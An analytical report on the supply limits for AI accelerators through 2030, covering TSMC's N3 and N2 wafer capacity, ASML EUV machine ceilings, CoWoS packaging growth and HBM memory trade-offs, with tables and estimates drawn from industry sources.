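Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon used about 12% of the world's advanced logic wafers in 2025, compared with over 90% of the packaging and high-bandwidth memory. (The earlier figure of about 10% comes from Epoch AI's separate data on chip components.) Wafer supply could still limit accelerator production, because each chip design works only on one node, or manufacturing generation, and by 2026 the node that most new accelerators use was in short supply.

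### The 12% estimate

TSMC's recent nodes are N5, N3 and N2, with A16 and A14 to follow. Epoch AI estimated world wafer production for the 3 nm and 5 nm generations combined by dividing TSMC's revenue from them by estimated wafer prices, then scaling up because TSMC has only about 90% of the world's advanced production. Chips shipped in 2025 came from wafers finished between September 2024 and August 2025. Production in that period totaled 3.2 to 3.5 million wafers, and 12% of that is about 400,000.

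Most accelerators of 2025, including Nvidia's Hopper and Blackwell, Google's TPUv6 and Amazon's Trainium2, used the 5 nm family, while Apple bought most of the N3 wafers. Google, Amazon and Nvidia then moved to N3 for TPUv7, Trainium3 and Rubin, which can't be made with spare N5 capacity.

SemiAnalysis founder Dylan Patel estimated in a March 2026 interview, *Deep dive on the 3 big bottlenecks to scaling AI compute*, that a gigawatt of data centre filled with Rubin GPUs needs 55,000 N3 wafers and 6,000 N5 wafers. Twenty gigawatts, roughly what he expected the United States to add in 2026, would take 1.1 million N3 wafers if all of it were Rubin. That is a third of the pool Epoch AI measured, but half of a year's N3 output at the 180,000 wafers a month that press reports expect by the end of 2026. The interviewer cited a SemiAnalysis projection that Nvidia would have around 70% of N3 capacity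 by 2027.

In January 2026, TSMC's management said that its own wafer supply, rather than electricity, was the main bottleneck for AI, according to Statementdog's *台積電 ADR (TSM) 2025 Q4 法說會逐字稿*. TSMC normally stops adding capacity to a node once it reaches its target, but in April chief executive C.C. Wei announced an exception for N3 (*Q1 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call*, 2026).

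### How soon accelerators could use every wafer

Over several years the pooled share matters more, because designers can move to new nodes and TSMC can convert its lines. If accelerators' use of wafers grows at a rate a each year and total supply at a rate s, then:

share in 2030 = 12% × ((1 + a) / (1 + s))⁵

If a is 80% and s is 20%, the share grows by a factor of 1.5 each year and reaches 91% in 2030. The result is very sensitive to both rates.

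| Growth in accelerator wafers | Supply grows 20% a year | Supply grows 25% a year | Supply grows 30% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% a year | 26% | 21% | 17% |
| 60% a year | 51% | 41% | 34% |
| 80% a year | 91% | 74% | 61% |
| 100% a year | 154% | 126% | 103% |

The share in the bottom row exceeds 100%, which is impossible, so in that case accelerator production would be using the entire wafer supply before the end of 2030. After that, its wafer use could grow only as fast as total supply.

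TrendForce's *TSMC Sees AI Wafer Demand Rising 11x From 2022–2026* reports a TSMC projection equivalent to growth of 82% a year, close to the recent growth in Nvidia's use of dies. Whether growth continues at about that rate depends partly on chip design. For compute sales to keep growing 2.5-fold a year, wafer use must grow 80% a year if compute per wafer rises 39% a year, but only 56% if it rises 60%.

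Supply growth of 20% is probably too low. Tom's Hardware's *Analyzing TSMC's fab expansion roadmap* reports that TSMC's combined N3 and N5 capacity is growing 25% a year from 2022 to 2027, and N2 will add further capacity. The table counts only accelerators, but AI data centres also need general-purpose processors (CPUs) and networking chips, and TSMC sees demand for both rising. The practical limit for accelerators is therefore well below 100%.

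### What TSMC is building

The table gives TSMC's own dates for volume production, except for the later Arizona fabs (chip factories), whose status comes from TrendForce. The latest dates are from the October 2026 earnings call, transcribed in *台积电法说会* (张, 2026).

| Node | Site | Volume production |
|---|---|---|
| N3 | Tainan, Taiwan: new fab | first half of 2027 |
| N3 | Arizona: second fab | third quarter of 2027 |
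| N3 | Tainan: a further fab | first half of 2028 |
| N3 | Kumamoto, Japan: second fab | 2028 |
| N2 | Hsinchu and Kaohsiung, Taiwan | began in late 2025; more lines starting in 2026 |
| N2 and A16 | Arizona: third and fourth fabs | no firm date; third under construction in May 2026 |
| A14 | Taichung, Taiwan | 2028 |

Tom's Hardware lists construction at Kumamoto as stalled, but TSMC said in October that the project was on schedule. The company plans 13 advanced fabs and packaging plants in Taiwan over the next several years and five or six abroad. It is also converting N5 lines to N3, which is fairly cheap because N3 can reuse 85% to 90% of the machines. Conversion eases the N3 shortage but does not increase total leading-edge capacity, because every converted line stops making N5 wafers.

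TSMC does not publish monthly capacity by node, so the usual figures come from the press. Mujtaba (2026), in *TSMC 3nm & 2nm Wafer Output To Be Boosted By 20%*, cites a report by the Taiwanese newspaper UDN that N3 capacity in Taiwan will reach 180,000 wafers a month by the end of 2026, instead of the planned 150,000, and that N2 will reach nearly 100,000. Tom's Hardware estimates about 90,000 for N2, based on TSMC's statement that N2's first-year capacity would be 45% higher than that of N3's first version, which earlier reports had put at 60,000.

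TSMC expects N2 and A16 capacity to grow 70% a year from 2026 to 2028, and in October it said that the N2 family's annual capacity would more than double in 2027. Annual output could double without any expansion during 2027. If lines climb steadily from near zero to 100,000 wafers a month during 2026, they average about 50,000 over the year, so keeping them at the December rate through 2027 would double annual output. The 70% could refer to either year-end rates or annual output. If it applies to year-end rates, N2 and A16 would reach about 290,000 wafers a month at the end of 2028. If it applies to annual output, they would average about 145,000 a month over that year.

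TSMC's budget also points to rapid growth. In July, the company raised its planned capital spending for 2026 from $52–56 billion to $60–64 billion, with 70% to 80% of it for advanced nodes (*Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call*, 2026). It has given no figure for 2027, but Goldman Sachs forecasts $85 billion, UBS forecasts $90 billion, and analysts surveyed by Bloomberg forecast $75 billion on average. The investment bank TD Cowen expects $100 billion in 2028 (Lapedus, *ASML posts results; Intel Puts High NA EUV Into Production*, 2026).

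TSMC's best-known commitment, its Arizona investment, is the hardest to convert into a number of wafers. In July the company added $100 billion, for a total of $265 billion. Wei said the new money would pay for perhaps four or more fabs, including packaging plants, but he would not give a schedule because the timing depends on the market, so little of this can safely go into a forecast for 2030.

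### From decision to volume output

Patel estimates that a fab takes two to three years to build, while a data centre can take as little as eight months. TSMC's figure of five to seven years is longer because it includes developing a new node. TSMC can build faster when the node already works. It announced the additional N3 fab in Tainan in October 2026 and expects volume production 15 to 20 months later, though it may have started preparing before the announcement.

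TSMC had finished the building for its second Arizona fab by April 2026, but it needs until the third quarter of 2027 to install the machines and start volume production. Output will start small, as it did with TSMC's N3 process, which entered volume production in late 2022. The first version of N3 reportedly took until the end of 2023 to reach 60,000 wafers a month.

A fab that takes three years to build would have needed a decision by mid-2026 to begin production by June 2029, the cutoff for a training run that starts in January 2030. A fab built as quickly as the one in Tainan would need a decision by about the end of 2027, or the end of 2026 to allow a year for reaching high output. By the end of 2027, TSMC will therefore have made most of the fab decisions that affect such a run.

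### Phones, Samsung and Intel

Phone chip production is the largest obvious source of extra wafers for accelerators. Apple is moving from N3 to N2, which frees N3 lines, and expensive memory may reduce phone sales. The relief is partly temporary, because accelerator designers will want N2 for future chips as well.

Phones still brought in 21% of TSMC's revenue in the third quarter of 2026, so Patel's argument that phones and PCs had no more capacity to give up seems too strong. High-performance computing, the category that includes accelerators, CPUs and networking chips, brought in 68%. If phone makers gave up half of their share, high-performance computing could grow by about 15%, which is three months of growth at 80% a year. The gain may be somewhat larger, because TSMC earns lower margins on phone chips, so their share of revenue understates their share of wafers. But this gain could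 happen only once, and phone makers are not yet leaving. TSMC's revenue from them rose 10% that quarter.

Samsung and Intel are the main alternatives for a designer who cannot get wafers from TSMC. Epoch AI estimates that they and any smaller producers together had about 10% of advanced production. Tom's Hardware reports that Fab 52, Intel's factory for its new 18A node, can make about 40,000 wafers a month when fully running. If those wafers were as productive as TSMC's N3, the whole factory could supply about 9 gigawatts of Rubin-class chips a year, but Intel needs some of that capacity for its own processors.

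Wei said that moving a chip to a new foundry (a factory that makes other companies' designs) takes about five years from choosing the technology to high-volume output. He has an obvious interest in saying so, but a designer that began switching in 2026 would have to be much faster than that to supply chips for a training run starting in 2030.

New factories built by TSMC's rivals might add less to total output than they produce, because they need the same lithography machines as TSMC. TD Cowen estimates that TSMC could get 38 of the 88 machines available in 2027, but would like about 45. Terafab, a factory planned by Elon Musk, would also need these machines. In October, Wei said that TSMC was discussing whether it could use some of Terafab's capacity, on condition that TSMC ran the plant.

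### The limit set by EUV machines

The finest layers of a leading-edge chip require extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines. Each costs $300 million to $400 million. Patel argued that by 2028 or 2029 these machines would become the tightest limit on AI chips. The argument has four premises:

1. One gigawatt of Rubin needs 55,000 N3 wafers, 6,000 N5 wafers and 170,000 DRAM wafers.
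2. Each N3 wafer goes through an EUV machine about 20 times, which makes 1.1 million passes. The N5 and DRAM wafers bring the total to about 2 million.
3. A machine processes about 75 wafers an hour and runs 90% of the time.
4. Chipmakers had 250 to 300 machines in early 2026. ASML would ship 70 in 2026, 80 in 2027 and a little over 100 a year by 2030, for a total of about 700.

The rest is arithmetic:

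75 × 24 × 365 × 0.9 ≈ 590,000 passes per machine per year

2,000,000 ÷ 590,000 ≈ 3.4 machines per gigawatt, which Patel rounds to 3.5

700 ÷ 3.5 = 200 gigawatts

The 200 gigawatts is the amount of chips the machines can make each year. The figure of 3.5 machines per gigawatt, which comes from the hourly rate, assumes that each machine works for a whole year, and the same machines can make another 200 gigawatts of chips the year after. Patel also said that the 52 gigawatts a year OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wants by 2030 is about 25% of the total, and later spoke of "200 gigawatts a year of AI chips".

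The 200-gigawatt ceiling is high, but it could still limit production. If compute sales grew 2.5-fold each year from 2025, they would reach about 1.3 billion H100e in 2030. Staying within the ceiling would then require 6.6 million H100e per gigawatt, more than five times what Google's Ironwood chips provide. The ceiling also assumes that no EUV capacity goes to phones, PCs or any other product.

### ASML's plans

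Patel's forecast for ASML already looks too low. ASML (2026) expects capacity for about 65 standard EUV machines in 2026, plans to add 30% in 2027 and is studying another 30% increase for 2028. Both increases together would raise capacity to about 110 machines in 2028, a level Patel did not expect until around 2030. Xinhua's *ASML explores capacity expansion beyond 30 pct increase for 2028* (2026) reports that the company said in October that even this expansion would not fully meet demand in 2027 and 2028, and that it was looking for ways to add more. Some customers were already interested in ordering for 2029 and 2030.

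The table applies Patel's 3.5 machines per gigawatt to three paths for ASML, starting from 275 machines and assuming that chipmakers retire none.

| ASML's output | Machines added, 2026–2030 | Installed by end of 2030 | Ceiling per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patel's forecast | 425 | 700 | 200 GW |
| ASML's figures to 2028, then flat | 480 | 755 | 215 GW |
| 30% growth every year to 2030 | 590 | 865 | 245 GW |

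In 2030 ASML would ship almost twice as many machines on the last path as on the first, but the ceiling would rise by less than a quarter, because most of the machines in use that year will have shipped before ASML's output had grown much.

Patel doubted that ASML could grow much faster, mainly because of its suppliers. Each machine has about 18 extremely precise mirrors and lenses from the German company Zeiss, where Patel guessed that fewer than a thousand people do this work. Developments in 2026 suggest that ASML has more room to grow than Patel thought. In Webull's *ASML Holding Q2 2026 Earnings Call* (2026), the company says it can carry out the two planned increases in its existing buildings. In September it also began building a second campus in Eindhoven.

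Faster machines could raise the ceiling more than extra ones. Patel deliberately left out improvements in speed, although ASML is raising the power of its light source and selling upgrades for machines already in use. If the average machine processed 100 wafers an hour instead of 75, 700 machines could support 267 gigawatts a year. New generations of DRAM reduce this gain because they need more EUV layers, as ASML noted in its July call (summarized in Statementdog's *艾司摩爾 (ASML) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿* (2026)). Intel has put ASML's next type of machine, High-NA EUV, into production, but it will add little to TSMC's output by 2030 because TSMC doesn't plan to adopt it until that year.

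The date of a training run lowers the ceiling considerably. ASML takes many months to disassemble each finished machine, fly it to the customer, and rebuild and test it there, so dies finished by June 2029 will come mostly from machines shipped by the end of 2028. ASML's figures imply about 535 such machines, enough for roughly 150 gigawatts a year. If AI got half of their capacity, the limit would be 75 gigawatts a year.

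### Whether machines or factories run out first

At Patel's figure of 55,000 N3 wafers per gigawatt, 200 gigawatts a year would take 11 million wafers, or about 917,000 a month. The press estimates for N3 and N2 total about 280,000 wafers a month at the end of 2026. Tripling both would still leave TSMC short, so its factories would limit output to less than 200 gigawatts a year even if ASML had spare machines.

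The two limits are connected, however, because TSMC cannot equip a fab without EUV machines. By Patel's figures, one machine can support about 2,500 N3 wafers a month. The 38 machines that TD Cowen expects TSMC to get in 2027 could therefore add about 94,000 wafers a month, and the 45 that TSMC wants could add 111,000. Epoch AI's estimate implies that TSMC was making about 250,000 N3 and N5 wafers a month in 2025, and N2 should bring the total to about 350,000 by the end of 2026. Adding 94,000 to that would be growth of about 27%, if newer nodes need no more EUV passes than N3. So 25% is a better guess for supply growth than 20%, and growth far above 30% is unlikely.

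In July TSMC said it did not foresee any bottlenecks to its expansion, but by October its chief financial officer, Wendell Huang, described equipment supply as tight. Patel was probably right that EUV machines would become a limit, and they may already be slowing TSMC's growth in 2027. The 200-gigawatt figure is much less reliable because it depends on machine speeds and EUV layer counts that will change before 2030.

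### Going back to older nodes

Chipmakers can make 7 nm chips without EUV by using deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines, an older and more plentiful type. These machines have lower resolution, so chipmakers expose the finest layers several times. Patel's interviewer pointed out that Nvidia's A100, a 7 nm chip from 2020, has about a third of the 16-bit speed of the much newer B100. Some of that gap comes from the B100's better design, which Nvidia could adapt to 7 nm. The interviewer guessed that old fabs might add another 50 or 100 gigawatts.

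Patel thought this possible if compute became valuable enough, but unlikely. Smaller transistors put more compute on each chip, and data moves much faster within a chip than between chips. Splitting a model across more chips that are each weaker therefore wastes more of their speed. As evidence, Patel said Blackwell runs some large models about 20 times as fast as Hopper, although its peak speed is only two or three times higher.

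The gap between Hopper and Blackwell is weaker evidence against 7 nm chips than it seems, because both use the same process generation. The gap reflects better networking and design, and Patel accepts that some of those improvements would work at 7 nm. The comparison also covers inference at a particular speed, not training. A stronger objection to 7 nm chips is that spreading the same compute over several times as many dies takes more electricity and more packaging, which was scarcer than wafers in 2025.

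## Advanced packaging capacity

In 2025, packaging limited accelerator production more than logic wafers did. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon used over 90% of the world's CoWoS packaging capacity that year. Accelerator designers can try to outbid phone makers for logic wafers, but almost no other industry uses CoWoS, so making more accelerators required new packaging lines.

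Epoch AI's *AI Chip Components* estimates that the four used 87% of the advanced packaging capacity, and its simulation gives almost no chance that they used all of it.

### How CoWoS works

TSMC makes the interposers on a separate silicon wafer. The interposers' wiring is much coarser than a logic die's, so TSMC can use older equipment. It etches narrow holes into the silicon and fills them with copper, which will later carry signals through the wafer. Machines then place tested logic dies and HBM stacks on the wafer and join them to it with thousands of tiny solder bumps. This step is the "chip on wafer" part of the name.

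Next, TSMC seals the gaps with resin, grinds down the back of the wafer until the copper shows, and cuts the wafer into units. It mounts each unit on a substrate, which connects the package to the server's circuit board. In capacity figures, a "CoWoS wafer" is a wafer of interposers, not a wafer that the logic dies were cut from.

Interposers are hard to enlarge. A standard lithography machine exposes at most 26 by 33 mm, or 858 square millimetres, at once. Engineers call this area a reticle and measure packages in multiples of it. In the original process, CoWoS-S, the interposer is one continuous piece of silicon, so TSMC has to stitch several exposures together to make a large one. Large, thin pieces of silicon also crack and warp easily. These problems limited CoWoS-S interposers to about 3.3 reticles.

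CoWoS-L replaces most of the silicon interposer with resin. Small silicon bridges provide dense wiring where two dies meet, and coarser copper wiring carries the other connections. This allows much larger packages, but they are harder to keep flat because resin, silicon and copper expand by different amounts when heated. Nvidia used CoWoS-S for Hopper and moved to CoWoS-L for Blackwell.

### The shortage of 2023

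Few products needed CoWoS before the AI boom, so TSMC had built little capacity for it when demand for H100s surged. In September 2023 Mark Liu, then TSMC's chairman, said the company could meet only about 80% of its customers' demand for CoWoS. He expected the shortage to ease in about a year and a half. By the end of 2026 TSMC should have roughly nine times the capacity it had at the end of 2023, but its customers still face a shortage.

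### Capacity and targets

Epoch AI's capacity figures for 2023 to 2025 come from SemiWiki, an industry website, and TrendForce. For 2026, TrendForce's *TSMC CoWoS Supply-Demand Gap Reportedly Seen Narrowing from 20% to 10%* (2026) relays estimates from investors quoted in a Taiwanese newspaper. The 2027 figure comes from equipment makers, via DIGITIMES and 东方财富网's *消息称台积电CoWoS 2027年月产能目标至少20万片* (2026). The 2028 figure has the weakest source, AsiaAI.FYI's *TSMC's CoWoS Shortage* (2026), which is an AI-drafted summary of an article by the Taiwanese outlet TechNews.

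| End of year | CoWoS wafers a month | Growth between midpoints | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 13,000–16,000 | – | Epoch AI |
| 2024 | 35,000–40,000 | 2.6× | Epoch AI |
| 2025 | 65,000–75,000 | 1.9× | Epoch AI |
| 2026, expected | 120,000–140,000 | 1.9× | TrendForce |
| 2027, target | at least 200,000 | 1.5× | 东方财富网 |
| 2028, target | 260,000 | 1.3× | AsiaAI.FYI |

TSMC originally planned capacity of 110,000 wafers a month for the end of 2026, according to the equipment makers, but will end up with more than 130,000.

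The targets for 2027 and 2028 may conflict. The equipment makers described 200,000 as the low end for 2027, and optimists in the market hoped for 240,000 to 260,000 by the end of that year. AsiaAI.FYI gives 260,000 "by 2028", which matches the top of that range if it means the start of 2028 but is a year later if it means the end. The difference would have a limited effect on output in 2027, because capacity that climbed steadily from 130,000 to 250,000 during the year would produce only 15% more wafers than capacity that climbed to 200,000.

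Several other reports repeat the 200,000 figure, including *台积电拟上调先进封装价格10%-20%，英伟达、AMD成本承压* (许). They may all rely on the same suppliers, and *TSMC CoWoS output reportedly to reach at least 200K wafers in 2027* (Chen, 2026) attributes the number to "market chatter". TSMC's public statements offer a better check. In May the company forecast that CoWoS capacity would grow more than 80% a year from 2022 to 2027, or about 19-fold. To reach 200,000 wafers a month at that rate, TSMC would have needed about 10,600 a month in 2022, which is plausible given that it had 13,000 to 16,000 a month in 2023.

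TrendForce expects the whole industry to approach 200,000 wafers a month in 2026. That total includes 50,000 to 60,000 from companies other than TSMC, so it is different from the 2027 target of 200,000.

Equipment could delay the expansion. In July, Chen said the wait for new packaging machines was seven to nine months or more, and TSMC had not yet divided its orders among the suppliers. HardverFokusz.hu's *Drágulhat a TSMC fejlett chipcsomagolása* (2026) gives six to eight months for machines, but three years for a new plant to reach full output. TSMC can therefore still add machines to existing buildings for 2027, but a plant that opens that year may not reach full output until 2030.

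A training run that starts in January 2030 can use only packages that TSMC finishes by about August 2029, because they must then be shipped and installed.

### From packaging wafers to accelerators

The number of accelerators per CoWoS wafer depends mainly on package size. A 300 mm wafer has an area of about 70,700 square millimetres, and a 5.5-reticle package takes up 4,719, so area alone would allow 15. Fewer fit in practice because square packages leave gaps around the edge of a round wafer. The table shows how many square packages fit if the outer 3 mm of the wafer is unusable. The dates for the 5.5- and 14-reticle sizes are from TrendForce. TSMC confirmed on its October call, transcribed by 张, that the 9- and 14-reticle sizes are in development.

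| Package size | Status | Packages per wafer |
|---|---|---|
| 3.3 reticles | largest CoWoS-S | 17 |
| 5.5 reticles | in mass production | 10 |
| 9 reticles | in development | 5 |
| 14 reticles, 20 HBM stacks | planned for 2028 | 3 |
| about 17 reticles, 24 HBM stacks | planned for 2029 | 2 |

TSMC has said only that the 24-stack package will be larger than 14 reticles. The 17 in the last row is an estimate based on the assumption that the package grows in proportion to its memory.

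Actual counts also depend on each package's shape and on yield. Epoch AI's estimates for 2025 work out to about 36 TPUs per wafer for Google and about 12 GPUs per wafer for Nvidia, although unsold GPUs make Nvidia's number too low.

Wafers, packages and compute can therefore grow at very different rates. On the lower path, TSMC would reach 200,000 wafers a month at the end of 2027 and 260,000 at the end of 2028. If capacity climbed steadily within each year, annual output would rise 2.3-fold, from 1.2 million wafers in 2026 to 2.76 million in 2028. If every package measured 5.5 reticles in 2026 and 14 in 2028, the number of packages would fall by 31%, from 12 million to 8.3 million. Each one would be 2.5 times as large, so total compute would grow about 1.8-fold if compute per unit of area stayed the same.

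The real change will be less abrupt, because 14-reticle packages are only due to start production in 2028. But a forecast based on today's number of packages per wafer will overestimate the number of accelerators, and one that counts packages without adjusting for their size will underestimate total compute.

HardverFokusz.hu reports that machines process fewer units per hour when packages have bigger chips and more HBM stacks, and that testing takes longer. A line's rated capacity in wafers may therefore be lower for 14-reticle packages than for current ones.

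The next table shows how much compute each wafer would have to carry for accelerator sales to keep growing 2.5-fold a year. The figures don't account for the eight weeks between packaging and shipment, which would raise them slightly.

| Year | CoWoS wafers | Sales at 2.5× a year (H100e) | H100e needed per wafer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 645,000 | 13.5 million | 21 |
| 2026 | 1,200,000 | 32 million | 27 |
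| 2027 | 1,980,000 | 80 million | 40 |
| 2028 | 2,760,000 | 200 million | 72 |

These numbers look achievable with Rubin. Each Rubin GPU counts as 8.8 H100e, so a wafer would carry about 88 H100e even if each package took up the full 5.5 reticles. If most accelerators matched that, the planned capacity could support 2.5-fold growth through 2028. A 14-reticle package with the same compute per unit of area would lower the total to about 67 H100e per wafer, slightly less than 2028 requires.

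Growth of 2.5-fold a year becomes much harder to sustain after 2028. If TSMC stopped at 260,000 wafers a month, another year at that rate would need 160 H100e per wafer, nearly twice the Rubin figure. 许 reports that demand for advanced packaging has spread to server CPUs, so accelerators will not get all of the capacity either.

### Whether the shortage is easing

In June 2026, investors expected the gap between CoWoS supply and demand to narrow from about 20% to about 10% by the end of the year, and to shrink further in 2027. TrendForce similarly expected the severe shortage to begin easing by 2027, as TSMC expanded its capacity by more than 60% and some orders moved to other companies.

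A month later, C.C. Wei described TSMC's packaging capacity as "so tight that now it limits my customers' growth". On TSMC's July call, he also said that packaging was still in shortage and that "the gap is bigger" (also reported in Wang, 2026, *TSMC's CoWoS capacity remains 'extremely tight' as OSAT partners ramp expansion*). CoWoS was still in short supply in September, according to Chen. In late October, Tom's Hardware relayed reports, which TSMC had not confirmed, that TSMC might charge up to 20% more for CoWoS (*TSMC reportedly weighs 20% CoWoS price increase*).

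Both accounts could be right about mid-2026, since a 20% gap is enough to hold back customers, but they disagree about which way the gap is moving. Wei's evidence is stronger because he sees the orders. He was also explaining why he welcomed a competitor's product, and a company with spare capacity would have little reason to welcome one. A supplier planning a 20% price increase probably does not expect the shortage to end within months. The investors' forecast also resembles Liu's in 2023, which underestimated how fast demand would grow.

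Over a longer period, packaging should be easier to expand than wafer production because it costs much less. TSMC plans to spend 10% to 20% of its 2026 budget ($6 billion to $13 billion) on packaging, testing, masks and other items combined, compared with at least $42 billion on advanced nodes. Wei said the company moves money between wafer fabs and packaging to buy whichever machines are the bottleneck. Recently these have included testers, which some new products need in larger numbers.

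### Capacity outside TSMC

The nearest substitutes come from OSATs, companies that package and test chips made by others. The two largest are ASE of Taiwan and Amkor of the United States. TrendForce estimates outside capacity at 50,000 to 60,000 wafers a month, which would add more than 40% to TSMC's own capacity in 2026. TrendForce does not break the figure down by company, and it probably overstates the gain. TSMC has long sent some finished interposer units to OSATs for mounting on substrates. If part of the outside capacity covers only this last step, adding it to TSMC's total counts the same packages twice.

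According to AsiaAI.FYI, Amkor and the Taiwanese chipmaker UMC are receiving orders that TSMC cannot fill. Amkor also agreed in 2024 to package chips from TSMC's Arizona fabs at a plant it is building nearby. Those chips would then not have to be sent to Taiwan for packaging, but the plant would add to world capacity only if TSMC kept its own packaging lines full.

TSMC also buys interposers from other companies. The news site Wallstreetcn reported in October that TSMC had given the American chipmaker GlobalFoundries a $2 billion order for silicon interposers. Buying interposers frees TSMC's equipment and staff for the later packaging steps, which are still needed.

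Intel's alternative, EMIB (embedded multi-die interconnect bridge), connects neighbouring dies with small silicon bridges set into the substrate under their edges, so it needs no interposer. A newer version, EMIB-T, also passes power and signals vertically through the bridges. According to AsiaAI.FYI, Intel is positioning it for custom chips from customers such as Google and Amazon.

Wei welcomed EMIB-T because chips that Intel packages can still contain TSMC logic dies, and TSMC earns most of its revenue from wafers. However, he knew of its progress only "according to the newspaper", and neither he nor AsiaAI.FYI gave a volume. EMIB also moves the difficult wiring into the substrate, and Broadcom already reports a substrate shortage. EMIB-T could add useful capacity before 2030, but there is not yet enough evidence to estimate how much.

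TSMC's own approach to larger packages is CoPoS (chip-on-panel-on-substrate), which replaces the round wafer with a rectangular panel. Three 14-reticle packages measuring 100 by 120 mm fit on a wafer, but six would fit on a square panel 310 mm wide, which has only 36% more area.

TSMC set up a research line for CoPoS in 2025 and plans pilot production for mid-2027, according to TrendForce. Nvidia's Feynman, a later generation than Rubin, is likely to use it first, with full production between 2028 and 2029. Even on that schedule, accelerators packaged on panels would make up only a small part of those available in January 2030, because packages would have to be finished by August 2029 to arrive in time.

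TSMC is also developing packages as large as a wafer. A package made with its System on Wafer process should hold up to 64 HBM stacks on more than 40 reticles, compared with 60 stacks on a wafer divided into three 14-reticle packages. TSMC has made a version without memory since 2024 and plans the version with HBM for 2029.

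## High-bandwidth memory and its competition with ordinary DRAM

By the end of 2025, high-bandwidth memory (HBM) had replaced packaging as the tightest limit on accelerator production. CoWoS packaging lines have few other customers, but memory makers can use the same wafers to make either HBM or the DRAM that goes into phones, PCs and servers. During 2026, a general memory shortage raised the price of ordinary DRAM so much that it became more profitable than HBM.

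### How an HBM stack is built

To make high-bandwidth memory, a manufacturer starts with DRAM wafers much like any others. It makes thousands of copper-filled holes through each die, as TSMC does in an interposer. It then grinds the wafer thinner than a sheet of paper, adds tiny solder bumps and cuts the dies apart. Finally, it stacks 8, 12 or 16 dies on a base die, which passes data between the stack and the accelerator, and bonds the layers together.

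Stacking allows far more connections along the edge of the logic die. Patel calculates that a stack of HBM4, the generation in Nvidia's Rubin, has 2,048 data connections in a strip about 13 mm wide. At 10 billion transfers a second each, they move about 2.5 terabytes a second. DDR5, the current standard for PCs and servers, would fit 64 to 128 connections in the same strip and move 64 to 128 gigabytes (GB) a second, at most a twentieth of the HBM4 rate.

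Patel's interviewer asked whether accelerators could use ordinary DRAM anyway, since an AI agent working alone for hours may not need quick answers. Patel thought the chip's arithmetic units would sit idle waiting for data, and that customers would not want the slower model. As evidence, he estimated that Anthropic could already cut the price of its Opus model by a factor of four or five by running it at half speed, but had not done so. His argument is about inference. Slow memory might hurt training less, because training reuses each piece of data more often once it is on the chip, but the leading training accelerators all use HBM.

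### The trade ratio

One bit of HBM takes more wafer area than one bit of ordinary DRAM, partly because the copper-filled holes and extra circuits take up space on each die that could have stored data. The base die also uses silicon but adds no storage. A single bad die or bond can ruin a whole stack, which wastes the good dies in it.

The combined effect is measured by the trade ratio, the number of bits of ordinary DRAM that a maker gives up for each bit of HBM. Micron's *Fiscal Q1 2026 Earnings Call Prepared Remarks* (2025) put it at 3 to 1 against DDR5, when HBM3E was the main product, and said it rises with each generation. In June 2026 the company said "more than three times", according to S&P Global (2026), and at a chip conference in August it warned again that the ratio is rising (Tom's Hardware's *Micron warns HBM wafer penalty is widening with every generation*). Micron gave no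 figure for HBM4 in these statements. Patel's rough figure is 4 to 1, so 3 to 4 is a reasonable range.

If a maker moves W wafers to HBM, each wafer could have held b gigabytes of ordinary DRAM, and the trade ratio is r, then:

ordinary DRAM lost = W × b

HBM gained = W × b / r

If memory makers move 30,000 wafers a month from ordinary DRAM to HBM, and HBM needs three times as much wafer area per bit, they gain as many bits of HBM as 10,000 wafers of ordinary DRAM would hold. Total memory output then falls by the equivalent of 20,000 DRAM wafers a month. If HBM needs four times as much area per bit, the gain is equivalent to 7,500 wafers and the total falls by 22,500.

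By the same calculation, making the 288 GB of HBM in one Rubin GPU displaces 864 to 1,152 GB of ordinary DRAM. That would be enough for 72 to 96 iPhones, using Patel's figure of 12 GB each.

### Who makes HBM

Counterpoint Research put SK Hynix's share of HBM shipments at 62% in the second quarter of 2025, compared with 21% for Micron and 17% for Samsung. Micron said on its June call that it aims to hold the same share of HBM as of DRAM overall (杨宸, 2026, *手握千亿美元保底长单*). Its DRAM revenue was at least $39 billion in the quarter that ended on 3 September, about a fifth of the $192.6 billion that TrendForce estimates for the whole industry in the third quarter. Micron's 21% share of HBM in 2025 was therefore already near its goal.

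Samsung's share was low because Nvidia would not accept its best HBM. Reuters reported in May 2024 that Samsung's HBM had failed Nvidia's tests because of heat and power consumption, which Samsung disputed. Nvidia reportedly did not approve Samsung's 12-layer HBM3E until September 2025, about a year and a half after Samsung developed it. Samsung was much quicker with HBM4 and announced its first commercial shipments in February 2026. Its share of HBM has probably risen since then. Samsung still leads in total DRAM revenue, but it lost ground there in the third quarter of 2026, while SK Hynix grew fastest (Evertiq's *DRAM revenue jumps 24.5% as cloud giants keep ordering* (2026)).

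The delay matters for forecasts because a memory maker's HBM capacity adds nothing to the supply of a particular accelerator until the accelerator's designer has approved the memory.

Micron estimates the HBM market at $18 billion in 2024 and $35 billion in 2025, figures that Epoch AI also uses. In December 2025 Micron forecast that the market would grow about 40% a year and reach around $100 billion in 2028, two years earlier than it had previously expected. In September 2026 it still said that HBM demand would grow faster than demand for ordinary DRAM through 2028.

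### How many accelerators the memory allows

The table shows how far one billion gigabytes of HBM would go if makers used all of it in a single type of chip.

| Accelerator | HBM per chip | HBM per H100e | Chips per billion GB | H100e per billion GB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 80 GB | 80 GB | 12.5 million | 12.5 million |
| H200 | 141 GB | 141 GB | 7.1 million | 7.1 million |
| B200 | 192 GB | 77 GB | 5.2 million | 13 million |
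| B300 | 288 GB | 115 GB | 3.5 million | 8.7 million |
| TPUv7 | 192 GB | 83 GB | 5.2 million | 12 million |
| Rubin | 288 GB | 33 GB | 3.5 million | 31 million |

Rubin has as much memory as the B300 but 3.5 times the 8-bit speed, so a shift to Rubin would let the same supply of HBM support much more 8-bit computing. The gain is much smaller in 16-bit training, where a Rubin is only four times as fast as an H100 and so uses 72 GB of HBM for each H100 it replaces.

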